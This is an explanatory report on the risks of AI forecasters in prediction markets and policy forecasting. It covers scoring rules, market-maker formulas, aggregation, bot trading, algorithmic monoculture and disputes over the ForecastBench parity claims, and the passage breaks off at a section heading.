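# Risks of AI Forecasters at Scale in Prediction Markets and Policy Forecasting

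## How forecasts are scored, priced and combined, and where AI now takes part

An AI forecaster is a language model, like those behind ChatGPT and Claude, that estimates the probabilities of future events, usually with search tools and a set procedure. AI forecasters now predict elections, wars, prices and the effects of policies about as well as leading human forecasters, at low cost and in large numbers. Some trade in prediction markets, where people buy and sell contracts on future events. Others can be used for policy forecasting, which informs public decisions. When many of them do this at once, they may all make the same mistake, outsiders may manipulate them, their forecasts may change the events they predict, and their users may come to focus mainly on questions that can be scored. Weighing these risks requires knowing how markets price forecasts, how tournaments score them, and how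 much of this work AI already does.

### Contracts and prices

The standard contract in a prediction market pays $1 if an event happens and nothing if it does not. Suppose a "yes" contract on a ceasefire by June sells for 30 cents. A trader who puts the chance at 40% expects to gain 10 cents per contract by buying, while one who puts it at 20% expects to gain by selling or, equivalently, by buying "no" at 70 cents. Buying raises the price and selling lowers it until the money on the two sides balances, so a price of 30 cents can be read as the market's estimate of a 30% chance. When the date comes, someone rules on whether the event happened, and this ruling, called the resolution, determines who gets paid.

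Reading the price as a probability is an approximation. Crane and Strumpf (2026), in *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets*, point out that the relationship between price and belief depends on how beliefs and stakes vary among traders. Their benchmark treats the price as the average belief weighted by dollars. If traders with $900 between them put the probability at 20% and traders with $100 between them put it at 70%, the benchmark price is 25%, regardless of how many people are in each group. An AI forecaster therefore influences this price in proportion to its money, so even a thousand AI forecasters with small accounts may have little effect.

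### Scoring a forecast

Outside markets, forecasters usually compete for a score. The most common is the Brier score, which carries the name of the meteorologist Glenn Brier. Take the gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not), square it, and average over the questions. Lower is better. Here are two invented forecasters on three invented questions:

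| Question | Outcome | A's forecast | A's squared error | B's forecast | B's squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Central bank cuts rates in March | 1 | 0.95 | 0.0025 | 0.70 | 0.09 |
| Ceasefire collapses by June | 0 | 0.05 | 0.0025 | 0.30 | 0.09 |
| Bill passes this session | 0 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.60 | 0.36 |
| Brier score (average) | | | 0.272 | | 0.180 |

A came closer on two of the three questions but still did worse overall, because squaring the errors penalizes a confident miss heavily. A would have done better by answering 0.5 every time, which scores 0.25 whatever the outcome.

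The Brier score is a proper scoring rule: a forecaster expects the best score by reporting the probability it believes. Write p for the belief and q for the report. The expected score is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p),

and the right-hand side is smallest when q = p. Some reasonable-looking rules lack this property. If the rule averaged plain gaps instead of squared ones, a forecaster who believed 0.7 would do best to report 1. The algebra also assumes that p stays put when the forecaster announces q. A forecast that alters the event breaks that assumption, and the guarantee of honesty goes with it.

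A good score requires calibration, which means that events given a 30% chance happen about 30% of the time. Calibration alone is not enough. In a city where it rains on three days in ten, a forecaster who says 30% every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't show which days are more likely to be rainy.

Brier scores can mislead when they rest on few events. Crane and Strumpf scored daily forecasts of the 2024 US presidential race. Markets without a tight cap on stakes scored between 0.166 and 0.185, against 0.241 to 0.252 for three leading poll-based models. But those forecasts all concern one election, and the markets scored better because they gave the winner a higher chance. The markets also did better in the battleground states and in nineteen Senate races. In 24 House districts, however, the FiveThirtyEight model did better, scoring 0.192 against 0.241 for Kalshi, a US-regulated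 exchange. Those House contracts drew under $250,000 in total, which suggests that market prices deserve less trust when little money is staked.

### A market maker that runs on a formula

Every trader needs someone to trade with. On Kalshi and its main rival, Polymarket, that is another trader. A small market, such as one inside a company, may have nobody willing to take the other side, and the economist Robin Hanson designed a formula to fill the gap: the logarithmic market scoring rule. A program quotes a price at all times and sells to anyone who asks. It keeps count of the "yes" contracts (y) and "no" contracts (n) it has sold, and computes a cost function

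C(y, n) = b · ln(e^(y/b) + e^(n/b)).

A buyer pays the amount by which the purchase raises C. The price of the next small slice of "yes" is the slope of that function,

price = e^(y/b) / (e^(y/b) + e^(n/b)),

which always lies between 0 and 1. The market's sponsor chooses b, and a larger b means that it takes more money to move the price.

Suppose b = 100 and nothing has been sold yet, so the price is 0.5. To raise the price to 0.8, a trader must bring e^(y/100) to 4, which means buying 100 · ln 4, or about 139 contracts. They cost 100 · ln(4 + 1) − 100 · ln(1 + 1) = 100 · ln 2.5, about $92. If the event happens, the trader collects $139, a profit of about $47. If it does not, the trader loses the $92. A trader who believes the probability is 0.8 expects to gain about $19, and would expect less from stopping at a lower price or pushing to a higher one, so the formula rewards honest trading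 just as a proper scoring rule rewards honest reporting. A trader who believes the probability is 0.5 but still pushes the price to 0.8 expects to lose about $22. The sponsor's loss cannot exceed b · ln 2, here about $69, which is in effect a subsidy for information. All these amounts grow in proportion to b, so at b = 10,000 the same price move costs about $9,200.

### Combining forecasts

Averaging several forecasts usually beats picking one. If n forecasters make independent errors with mean zero and the same variance σ², the error of their average has variance σ²/n, because one forecaster's overestimate tends to cancel another's underestimate. If each forecaster is typically off by 20 points, the average of 25 forecasts is typically off by 4. The gain shrinks, and can almost vanish, when forecasters miss the same questions in the same direction.

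Even then, the Brier score of an average forecast is never worse than the average of the individual scores. Averaging A and B from the table gives a score of 0.208, which beats the mean of their scores (0.226) but not B alone.

Modern tournament forecasting began with a contest run from 2011 to 2015 by IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency. Five research teams submitted daily probabilities on geopolitical questions. The Good Judgment Project, led by Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers at the University of Pennsylvania, recruited thousands of volunteers and won by such a margin that IARPA dropped the other teams after two years. Its experiments showed that a short training in probabilistic reasoning improved Brier scores, and that working in teams improved them further. Each year the project named roughly the top 2% of its volunteers superforecasters. Most kept their lead the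 following year, which luck alone would not explain.

The project got its best combined forecasts by giving more weight to people with good records and then moving the average further from 50%. The second step makes sense because, if several people with different evidence each say 70%, their combined evidence supports a figure above 70%.

### Inside an AI forecaster

AI forecasters work in much the same way, with copies of a model in place of volunteers. In one well-documented case, Alur, Stadie and colleagues built a system at the hedge fund Bridgewater that matched superforecasters on one standard test (*AIA Forecaster*, 2025).

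The system gives a yes-or-no question to several copies of a language model, which work separately. Each copy writes a search query, reads the news articles it finds, and uses them to write its next query. After some rounds of searching, it reasons in writing about the evidence and gives a probability. The copies' searches can diverge widely. Any single run is unreliable because it may miss the key article, rely too heavily on the wrong base rate (how often such events usually happen), or reach an odd answer by chance.

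So the system combines the runs. Alur and colleagues found the plain average hard to beat. When they asked a model to read all the forecasts and settle on a number, it was substantially less accurate than the average because it gave too much weight to outliers. A supervisor model with a narrower job did better. It looks for points on which the runs disagree, searches further to settle them, and only then gives a probability.

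The last step is a statistical correction. Language models tend to give probabilities too close to 0.5, such as 0.6 when 0.85 would be right. Alur and colleagues suspect that training on human feedback causes this. To correct for it, they use Platt scaling, which moves the forecast toward 0 or 1, much as the Good Judgment Project did with its averaged forecasts.

Suppose five copies answer 0.62, 0.58, 0.66, 0.60 and 0.35. The plain average is 0.56. The supervisor finds that the fifth copy relied on an outdated article and settles on 0.62. A correction that doubles the log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), then raises 0.62 to 0.73. The procedure can correct an error made by one copy, but it is much less able to correct an error that all five share. The copies are not independent forecasters, because they run on the same model and search the same news database.

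### The size of the markets

Combined monthly volume on Kalshi and Polymarket rose from under $5 billion in September 2025 to about $24 billion in April 2026, according to Pew Research Center's *Trading volume on prediction markets has soared in recent months* (2026). By July it had reached $53 billion (Radde, *Prediction markets’ trading volume doubled between May and July*, 2026). Prediction market volume hit a record $123.6 billion in October, according to Basis Desk's *Prediction Markets Hit Record $123.6B October Volume* (2026), which cites the investment firm a16z crypto. This figure is less well supported than the earlier ones because Basis Desk publishes AI-written news.

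Such totals overstate the money at stake. They typically count each contract at the $1 it might pay, so a trader who spends $4 on 100 contracts at 4 cents adds $100 to the volume. Parlays pay only if several outcomes all come true, so they sell cheaply and inflate the totals. Kalshi's volume in the third quarter of 2026 was about $142 billion. *What We Learned About Robinhood And Prediction Markets In Q3 Earnings* (Gouker, 2026) puts the part that involved parlays at about $68 billion. Some trading is also artificial. Columbia University researchers estimated that wash trading, in which users rapidly buy and sell the same contracts, made up an average of 25% of activity on Polymarket over three years, according to Bloomberg's *Polymarket Volume Inflated by ‘Artificial’ Activity, Study Finds* (2025).

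Sports are the largest category on both Kalshi and Polymarket. Between July 2024 and the spring of 2026, they made up 80% of volume on Kalshi and 39% on Polymarket, while politics made up 4% and 32%, according to the Pew Research Center. On one Sunday in September 2026, the NFL alone accounted for 59% of prediction-market volume, according to ReadWrite's *Prediction Market Volume* (2026). Radde (2026), in *How the 2026 Midterms Played Out on Kalshi and Polymarket*, found that the midterm elections drew $2.7 billion in total. That is about a twentieth of the volume in July alone.

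Most markets on questions that might inform a decision are small. In a 2026 essay in the magazine Asterisk, the head of the AI forecasting company FutureSearch sorted thousands of markets by potential usefulness and found that the median useful one now draws about $42,000 in trades. At that size, one well-funded trader, human or AI, could plausibly set the price.

### How much of the trading AI does

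Software probably does most of the trading on Polymarket, whose public ledger records every trade. *Most prediction market traders are losing money while bots rack up gains*, by Silverman, Popper and Patino, uses the finance professor Joshua Della Vedova's definition of a bot as an account that averages at least 50 trades per active day or makes 1,000 trades in the whole record. The typical bot made 89 trades per active day, compared with 2.2 for everyone else. *100,000 Polymarket Accounts Booked Four-Figure Losses Since 2025, Bloomberg Finds*, BeInCrypto's summary of the same analysis, reports that bots were about 5% of accounts and produced 75% of the volume.

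Very active accounts also dominate trading on Kalshi. Crane and Strumpf found that in the month before the 2024 election, traders who made more than 5,000 trades accounted for 79% of volume. They averaged over 150 trades a day, more than most people would make by hand.

Much of this software does no forecasting. An arbitrage program looks for a "yes" at 46 cents and a "no" at 51 cents on the same question, buys both for 97 cents, and collects $1 whatever happens. Another sort watches the price of bitcoin on a crypto exchange and buys 15-minute bitcoin contracts on Polymarket before their price catches up. Chepkova (2026), in *Prediction Markets Are Turning Into a Bot Playground*, cites an estimate that arbitrage took about $40 million out of Polymarket in the year to April 2025. High-frequency traders can also spot suspected insiders on the public ledger and profit from their moves, as Anti-Corruption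 Data Collective's *Insider Risks in Polymarket Political Markets* (2026) describes. Della Vedova found that ordinary traders picked the right outcome more often than bots did. The bots came out ahead because they got in earlier and at better prices, which makes them closer to market makers than to forecasters, in the reading of Quantpedia's *Who Profits from Prediction Markets?*

Trade counts are therefore weak evidence of language model use. High counts include arbitrage programs and perhaps some very active people, but miss an AI forecaster that reads the news and trades twice a day. Pew Research Center's *What we know about the typical Polymarket user* (2026) has the same limit. It found that 11% of about 12,000 sampled accounts made at least 1,000 trades in six weeks, but its data do not identify who or what made them.

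Figures that specifically cover AI tend to come from companies with a commercial interest. Digital Today reports a claim by the analysis platform LayerHub that more than 30% of wallets are linked to AI agents. The claim appears in an article on Valory, whose Polystrat agent trades on Polymarket for its users. It doesn't measure the agents' share of trading, and the ledger does not record what kind of software placed an order. There is no good public figure for the share of trading done by language-model forecasters.

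Some AI systems clearly do trade. *Prediction Arena* (2026) gives language models real money to trade on Kalshi and Polymarket. On Polymarket, its agents keep searchable notes on market patterns and write plans for later rounds of trading. Valory counted more than 4,200 trades by Polystrat in the month after its launch. *Institutional trading on Kalshi jumped 4,124% in six months* (Chernikova, 2026) reports that hedge funds are testing models on the exchange, though a fund's "model" need not be a language model. An economist at Kalshi attributes most of the growth in institutional trading to parlays.

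### Tournaments, companies and governments

AI forecasters also compete where no money changes hands. The forecasting website Metaculus runs a competition series for bots, with new questions every week. FutureSearch entered AI forecasters in a play-money market in January 2024 and says they beat most of the human traders, using models that now look primitive. Among companies, Bridgewater has published the most detail about how its system works.

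Government use is harder to document. The CIA and British intelligence analysts have experimented with internal prediction markets, as have Google and Microsoft, but the essay in Asterisk describes these trials as small, and they began as a way to pool human judgment. According to the essay, AI forecasts reach officials less formally, through chatbots. A policymaker who asks a chatbot whether a tariff will survive in court gets a forecast, often without a number, from a model that its developer has not trained to forecast accurately.

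## Three views of AI forecasters at scale

Even people who accept that AI forecasters are accurate disagree about what will happen when thousands of them trade and give advice. Some expect good forecasts on far more questions than humans could cover. Others expect many users to make the same mistake at the same time. Still others think that most policy questions have no useful probability, so making forecasts of them easy to produce does little good and may do harm.

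### Cheap forecasts for every question

Asterisk traces the hope behind prediction markets to Friedrich Hayek's 1945 argument that prices pool scattered knowledge better than any central planner could. But most prediction markets offer too little money to reward a person for days of research. AI forecasters can do that research for a few dollars.

*The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, a July 2026 post on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, makes the case for AI forecasters. Alexander wanted to know whether a philanthropic project to end respiratory infections such as the common cold would work. FutureSearch let him try its AI forecaster, and he asked it how likely the rate of colds was to halve by 2040. The system answered 7% and cited 212 sources, in five minutes and for $8. It gave several reasons, including that more than 200 viruses cause colds, that few people would keep using a nasal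 spray against a mild illness, and that the US doesn't count colds well enough to confirm a halving. A rival system from the company Preseen answered 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5% to 10%. The agreement is encouraging, but all three could be wrong, and nobody will know before 2040.

Nobody would have hired a human panel for this question. Alexander estimates that a panel takes tens of thousands of dollars and weeks of work, so institutions consult superforecasters only on a few very important matters. At $8, a curious reader can ask an AI while reading the news. This argument doesn't depend on AI being better than the best humans. AGI Friday's *Contra Scott Alexander on AI Superforecasting* objects that most events people care about are as chaotic as next month's weather, so even a much more intelligent forecaster could barely improve on a simple rule. That may be right, but an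 AI that only matched superforecasters would still give people better forecasts than they now have on almost every question they ask.

Alexander's other main point is that an AI adviser has no stake in the bet. Traders profit from gaps between the wording of a contract and what its readers think it means. Suppose a ceasefire contract pays only if both governments sign a document. Traders who have studied the rules will keep the price low if they expect the fighting to stop without one, which misleads anyone who reads the price as the chance of peace. A user can tell an AI forecaster what the question is meant to cover, and can also ask what effect a policy would have, even if no contract could pay out on the answer. However, an AI forecaster has no stake only if its operator has none, and both companies that Alexander consulted report trading profits, FutureSearch in stocks and Preseen on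 Kalshi.

Some researchers already publish AI forecasts to guide policy. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) introduced a dashboard on which several leading models estimate the chances of catastrophes without human forecasters. Its creators hope to inform the debate about the risk from AI, on which human estimates vary widely.

AI forecasters will sometimes disagree, perhaps because a company or government has biased one of them. Alexander would then trust the one that wins the others' money in prediction markets. Suppose forecasters A and B start with $500 each and bet on a series of events that each have an 80% chance of happening. A always says 80% and B always says 40%. Each divides all its money between "yes" and "no" in proportion to its forecast, so A puts $400 on "yes" and B puts $200. The price of "yes" settles at 60 cents, the average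 of their forecasts weighted by money. If the event happens, A ends up with $667 and B with $333, and the next price is 67 cents. After ten events, eight of which happen, A holds 97% of the money and the price is 79 cents. B now has little influence on the price, even though nobody had to judge which forecaster was better.

This works because A and B disagree. If both forecast 40%, the price would stay at 40 cents and neither would lose money to the other. Alexander expects hundreds of AI agents to bet on each question until almost no avoidable error remains. That could happen only if the agents' errors differ or someone else bets against them.

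### Many copies of a few models

Farmers who all plant the same crop can all lose it to the same disease. Computer scientists call a similar reliance by many people on one algorithm "algorithmic monoculture". Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, showed that it can do harm even without a failure that affects everyone at once.

In their model, two firms each want to hire one person from the same pool of candidates. Each firm ranks the candidates using either its own evaluator or an algorithm available to both. The algorithm is more accurate, but it gives both firms the same ranking. The firms then hire in random order, each taking its highest-ranked remaining candidate.

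In a hypothetical case, one of three candidates is worth 100 to a firm and the other two are worth nothing. A firm's own evaluator ranks the strong candidate first 60% of the time, and the algorithm does so 70% of the time. When either is wrong, the strong candidate is equally likely to come second or third.

| Firm 1 uses | Firm 2 uses | Firm 1 expects | Firm 2 expects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
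| Own evaluator | Own evaluator | 44 | 44 | 88 |
| Algorithm | Own evaluator | 50.5 | 40.5 | 91 |
| Algorithm | Algorithm | 42.5 | 42.5 | 85 |

Each firm does better with the algorithm whatever the other does. It gets 50.5 instead of 44 if the other firm doesn't use the algorithm, and 42.5 instead of 40.5 if the other firm does. So both adopt it and end up with 42.5, less than the 44 each would get if neither used it. They do worse because a second firm using the same list repeats the first firm's mistake and takes the next name down, while a second firm with its own evaluator often picks the strong candidate the first firm missed.

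Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that, under two conditions, however good two competing firms' own evaluators are, there is a more accurate algorithm that each firm will prefer whatever its rival does, but that leaves the two worse off in total. The first condition is that when two independent, equally accurate rankings disagree about the best candidate, the top choice on either list is worth more, on average, than the second choice on that list. The second is that a firm hiring second does better if the firm before it used a less accurate ranking.

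The proof imagines an algorithm that gradually improves. Write U_H and U_A for what a firm expects when it hires first, using its own evaluator or the algorithm. For a firm that hires second, add the first firm's method in front, so that U_AH is the value of using its own evaluator after its rival has used the algorithm. If the algorithm is only as accurate as the evaluators, a firm whose rival uses the algorithm prefers its own evaluator, by the first condition. If the algorithm is almost perfect, the firm prefers the algorithm. Somewhere in between the firm is indifferent, and at that point

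U_A + U_AA = U_H + U_AH < U_H + U_HH.

The inequality is the second condition. Its left side is the two firms' total when both use the algorithm, and its right side is their total when neither does. If the algorithm is only slightly better, both firms switch to it even though their total is lower than if neither had. In the invented example, this happens when the algorithm's accuracy is between 67% and 76%. Above 76%, both firms gain from sharing it.

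The losses in the paper's examples are small. In one, two firms choosing among three candidates lose about 4%. In another, each of three firms gets 0.551 instead of 0.552. Under one standard model of ranking errors, sharing makes no difference. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (Robert Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos, 2026) proves that firms choosing for themselves achieve at least half of the best possible total if the advice is more likely to put any two candidates in the right order than the wrong one. Without that condition, the loss can be arbitrarily large. A model with a systematic bias on some type of question could fail to meet the condition.

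A shared tool can worsen forecasters' combined judgment in a similar way, even though they don't compete for candidates. In the earlier example, averaging cut the typical error of 25 independent forecasters from 20 points to 4. If all 25 switch to the same AI forecaster, each one's typical error falls to 10 points, but the average's typical error rises to 10 because they all make the same mistakes. Real errors are neither fully independent nor identical, but *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) estimates that ten agents running on one model are equivalent to only about 1.4 independent forecasters.

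Shocks could make the damage much greater, and the usual comparison is with banks. Kleinberg and Raghavan quote the legal scholars Danielle Citron and Frank Pasquale, who wrote that lenders' converging methods of judging credit "failed spectacularly" when the economy changed. Shared risk models can also make a crisis worse. A bank with a limit on its possible losses has to sell assets when its model shows more risk, and such models often treat recent price swings as a sign of risk. One bank's sales barely move prices, but if twenty banks use the same model and hold the same bonds, they all sell together. The price drops, their models show even more risk, and they sell again, although each bank is following a prudent rule. *Decorrelating the Advice Layer* (2026) extends this concern to investors who take advice from AI agents built on a few models. *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026)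 quotes a similar warning about herding from Gary Gensler, a former chair of the US Securities and Exchange Commission.

The comparison fits prediction markets only partly. AI forecasters could together push a price the wrong way, but payouts still depend on the event, so anyone who sees the mistake can profit by betting against it and waiting. Policy advice has no such safeguard. If a finance ministry, a central bank and a grain importer all ask the same model whether a shipping lane will stay open, a wrong answer leaves all three unprepared. Asking a second AI forecaster may not help, because agents built on the same model can fail on the same inputs, as *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) points out.

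*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) replies that a quick analogy with crops doesn't show that sharing an algorithm is bad. The invented hiring case supports this, since a good enough algorithm was worth sharing. The danger depends on how much better the shared model is and how often its users are wrong at the same time.

### Questions that a probability does not answer

Alexander also asked the two AI forecasters about a US-China treaty to slow down AI. One gave it a 1% chance and the other 2.2%. People in his own movement were putting money and effort into such a treaty, and he did not give up on it. He decided the question was probably outside the range where AI forecasters are reliable. Skeptics of forecasting would say the same about most important policy questions.

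In *Radical Uncertainty* (2020), the economists John Kay and Mervyn King, a former governor of the Bank of England, distinguish resolvable from radical uncertainty. Uncertainty is resolvable if someone can look up the answer or calculate a probability from a known process, such as roulette or motor accidents. All other uncertainty is radical. Before Covid-19, they wrote that the world must expect an epidemic from a virus that did not yet exist. But Kay argues in *Radical uncertainty* that it makes no sense to ask how probable an outbreak in Wuhan in December 2019 was. On this view, a health ministry needed hospitals and supply chains that could cope with a range of epidemics, and it could not have worked out how to build them from a percentage.

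Many economists believe that a rational person must have a probability for everything, because inconsistent bets lose money. Someone who would pay 60 cents for a contract that pays $1 if a war starts, and 60 cents for one that pays $1 if it doesn't, would spend $1.20 to get $1. Kay answers that sensible people refuse most bets, since whoever offers one may know more than they do. They can say they don't know. They should then ask "what is going on here?", settle on the most plausible account, and choose a plan that will survive if that account is wrong.

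Kay also warns that many guesses at the same thing do not make a probability distribution. He had financial simulations in mind, but the point applies to AI forecasters. Fifty runs of one model show how much its answers vary, which may have little to do with how uncertain the event is.

Tournament results are evidence against the strictest form of this view. Kay quotes John Maynard Keynes, who listed the prospect of a European war among things whose probability no one can calculate. Superforecasters have since shown lasting skill on geopolitical questions, so their probabilities are informative. But Keynes also listed the price of copper twenty years ahead, and the contest that identified the superforecasters lasted only four years, too short to test forecasts over that span.

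Kay and King blame the 2008 financial crisis on people who mistook radical uncertainty for manageable risk, according to Law & Liberty's *Risk, Uncertainty, and the Lies We Tell Ourselves about the Difference*. A greater variety of models would have helped if the trouble was that banks used the same ones, but if Kay and King are right, banks using twenty different models could still have had the same false confidence.

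People also disagree about what to do when experts contradict each other. Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, recalls that in the 1980s Philip Tetlock noticed how often respected Cold War analysts contradicted each other, and wondered what "expert" even meant. Tetlock went on to score experts' predictions. Andy Stirling, who studies science policy at the University of Sussex, would rather show decision-makers the disagreement. His *Keep it complex*, published in Nature in 2010, describes 63 studies of the health and environmental costs of energy technologies. Many gave a narrow range of uncertainty or none, so a minister who read only one would not have known that results across the studies differed by many orders of magnitude and could justify almost any ranking of the technologies.

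Stirling wants advice to be "plural and conditional", setting out several reasonable interpretations and the assumptions and values behind each. His example is the Bank of England's Monetary Policy Committee, which reports its members' differing recommendations and reasons but still sets an interest rate. He also argues that a single definitive answer is easier for politicians to manipulate. When he presented advisers' views on genetically modified crops in this plural form, civil servants told him it would be "absolutely no use", but the responsible minister, Mo Mowlam, welcomed it. This is only one case, but it suggests that the demand for a single answer may come from a minister's staff.

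Some of these disagreements would remain even if everyone had the same facts. The decision about a pesticide can depend on whether people ask if it is safe, if it is tolerable, or if it is worse than the one farmers use now. A forecaster can give a probability only after someone has picked the question. An AI forecaster could produce a dozen forecasts under different assumptions with little effort, which would partly satisfy Stirling, but somebody would still have to choose the outcomes and assumptions.

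The history of prediction markets suggests that good forecasts often go unused. The Asterisk essay started with about 194,000 markets on Kalshi and Polymarket, excluded categories such as sports and crypto prices, and judged that 6,797 of the rest could be useful to someone. Those markets drew about $466 million a month in early 2026, equal to about 2% of all trading on the two exchanges in April. Most of that money went to a few subjects. Among markets meant to help people interpret the news, 85% of the volume was on US interest rates, which futures markets and professional economists already forecast. Three questions, about a government shutdown, a nominee for chair of the Federal Reserve and a TikTok ban, made up nearly half the volume on policy outcomes.

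Asterisk found demand for markets on risks such as war, which energy traders and shipping companies can use. In 2021, however, Kalshi ran weekly markets on Covid-19 cases and vaccinations, much as experts had recommended, and no hospital system or disease agency seems to have adopted them. The markets drew about $8,000 each, and some of their forecasts were far off. Metaculus has published well-calibrated forecasts for over ten years with little effect on institutions. A professional adviser to decision-makers argues in *Bloomberg terminals for the rest of us* that greater speed, scale and accuracy will not make forecasts useful to them.

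The Asterisk essay is more hopeful and argues that a chatbot can explain its forecast and help people act on it. The essay was written by the head of FutureSearch, who has a commercial interest in this conclusion. Such chatbots would get forecasts to more people, but they would not answer the objection from Kay, King and Stirling, who doubt that a probability is the right kind of advice.

### The facts in dispute

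Much of the disagreement between these views is about facts, though no experiment can settle whether a minister should hear one number or five conflicting opinions. Alexander's case requires AI forecasters that are accurate without copying the market price. Hundreds of them will improve a forecast only if their errors differ enough. If their errors are too similar, other traders must have the money and knowledge to correct the price. An adviser with no stake is also less useful if people who do have one can push the price, influence the event or its resolution, or plant false news where AI forecasters will read it.

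Even an honest and accurate forecast may change the event if enough people act on it. Governments most need to know what a policy would do. Alexander (2026) acknowledges in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that researchers have not yet shown that AI forecasters do as well on these questions as on ordinary ones. Even if they do, officials who rely on them might neglect goals that nobody can score.

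## How accurate AI forecasters are without the market price

By late 2026, the best AI forecasters were about as accurate as leading human forecasters on questions that resolve within a few months. It matters whether they can do this without copying the market price, because an AI trader that copies the price adds no information to it, and an official can look up the price for free. ForecastBench, the source of the best-known claim that AI has caught up, gives entrants a market price on half its questions. Metaculus runs a stricter comparison, in which AI forecasters cannot see the humans' forecasts.

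### The claim of parity

The Forecasting Research Institute, whose president is Philip Tetlock, runs ForecastBench. Half of the 500 questions in each round are "dataset questions", which a program generates from data series such as share prices or counts of armed clashes. The other half are "market questions" from Polymarket, Manifold, Metaculus and the RAND Forecasting Initiative. Some of these sites don't use money, so the "price" can be a crowd's combined forecast. Forecasts come in before the events happen, so, as Epoch AI notes, no model can have learned the answers in training.

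In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The top system, from Cassi AI, works much like Bridgewater's but combines forecasts from several models instead of copies of one. Its p-value against the superforecasters was 0.41, which means that if the two were equally accurate, luck would produce a gap at least this large 41% of the time. Entries from xAI and Google DeepMind had p-values between 0.14 and 0.16. Such results cannot prove that two forecasters are equally accurate, because a test with too few questions can miss a real difference.

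Cassi's system also ranked above the superforecasters on market questions, which no AI had done before. The institute considers market questions a better test of judgment, because language models gain an advantage on dataset questions by looking up data and working out base rates.

ForecastBench converts Brier scores to an index,

index = 100 × (1 − √Brier score),

so that answering 50% every time scores 50 and perfect foresight scores 100. In the figures that Harford gives, superforecasters score 68.9 and the best AI forecasters 68.8. Someone could also score 68.9 by giving 68.9% to events that all happen and 31.1% to events that all fail to happen. Both groups are therefore closer to guessing than to certainty.

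Ordinary members of the public score 62.8, and language models with no special tuning score a little over 61. An official who asks a general chatbot for a forecast will therefore probably get a less accurate one than the system that matched superforecasters would give. Alexander estimated in November that models such as ChatGPT and Claude were about six months behind the specialized systems and would match top humans by the end of the year.

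*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) reports that the human baseline is a single set of forecasts made by 39 superforecasters on July 21, 2024, and that only 57 of their market questions have resolved. The AI forecasters answered different questions, mostly much later. The institute adjusts for difficulty but acknowledges that this extrapolation becomes less reliable over time.

Good Judgment, a company that grew out of the Good Judgment Project and sells superforecasters' work, published a reply, *Not So Fast*, within days. The company objects that the superforecasters worked largely alone and barely updated their forecasts, although the project's experiments had shown that teams do better than individuals. The AI systems may therefore have matched superforecasters working below their best. Good Judgment also doubts that market questions test judgment about novel events. Two of the institute's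 examples were whether Messi would outscore Ronaldo at the World Cup and whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. Good Judgment has a commercial interest in human forecasting, but its objections rest on checkable facts about the benchmark.

ForecastBench scores are also comparable only if they are from the same date. In April, superforecasters led the nearest AI entrant on market questions by 80.3 to 75.8, according to Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*. By August they trailed by 75.6 to 76.6. Their score had fallen by almost five points, although their forecasts and the questions they answered had not changed. Dominus found that the score fell because the pool of market questions had become harder, and the index depends on the difficulty of all the questions in the pool.

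The institute scheduled a new round of superforecasts for fall 2026 and was still gathering them when Harford wrote about the benchmark that fall. Good Judgment fears that a round run like the last one would just give AI forecasters another fixed target to overtake. It would prefer a continuous contest in which people can update their forecasts and decision-makers choose the questions.

### What forecasters add to the price

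ForecastBench's standard prompt for each market question gives the market price from ten days before the forecast is due. The superforecasters also saw a price, and one wrote that "the current market price of 36% is about right." Dominus analyzed 423,396 forecasts on market questions that had resolved by August 2026 to find out what entrants added to the price. Of 527 entries, 442 did significantly worse than the market. None did significantly better after a correction for running 527 tests.

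The correction matters because a few entries will look good by luck. About 90 entries were not clearly worse than the market, and if none of them had a real advantage, about two would still appear to beat it. The two that appeared to were an entry from Cassi and the superforecasters' median. Both were central to the dispute before Dominus ran the analysis, so it is arguably reasonable to test them alone. Tested that way, they have p-values of 0.004 and 0.017 and beat the market's Brier score by 0.022 and 0.017, respectively. This is fair evidence that the best AI forecaster had information missing from the market price, and strong evidence that most entries did not.

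The figure of 442 makes the entrants look somewhat worse than they were. Dominus describes it as the number that lost to the price they were shown, but the underlying scores use the price on the day the forecasts were due, which was ten days newer and more accurate (a Brier score of 0.077 instead of 0.084). An entrant could fall short of that newer price just by copying the price in the prompt. Of the 273 entries on the published leaderboard, 204 (75%) did no better than they would have by copying the price in the prompt.

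The institute also runs its own baseline models on the same questions with and without the market price, which shows how much the price helps them. The table compares their typical scores with others from August. The right-hand column shows each index converted back into a Brier score.

| Forecasts on market questions | Index | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 50% every time | 50 | 0.250 |
| Baseline models without the price | 51.5 | 0.235 |
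| Baseline models with the price | 68.1 | 0.102 |
| The price in the prompt, copied | 70.93 | 0.085 |
| Superforecasters | 75.6 | 0.060 |
| Cassi | 76.6 | 0.055 |

The baseline models gain about 16 points from the price, but they would have done better by repeating it. Moving a forecast away from an accurate price by an amount d, for no good reason, raises the expected Brier score by d². The models scored about 0.017 worse than the price, as if they had moved every forecast 13 points from it in a random direction. Part of this loss may come from language models' tendency to avoid extreme probabilities, because half of the market questions have prices within 5 points of 0% or 100%. A model might, for example, turn a well-founded 2% into 15%.

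The score of 51.5 does not measure what a full AI forecaster can do without a price, because the baseline models lack the search tools and procedures that tournament entrants use. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (Li, Li and Cong, 2026) reports a similar result for six models given only the wording of 3,000 resolved Polymarket questions. On the later questions, four Claude models had Brier scores between 0.183 and 0.192, while always forecasting the share of those questions that resolved "yes" scored 0.216. Newer versions of Claude were no better than older ones, and one was slightly worse. These models date from 2025, but both tests suggest that a language model's memory contains little information about a particular future event. An AI forecaster has to get most of its accuracy from research, which can also turn up the market price.

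### Why a match with the price does not prove copying

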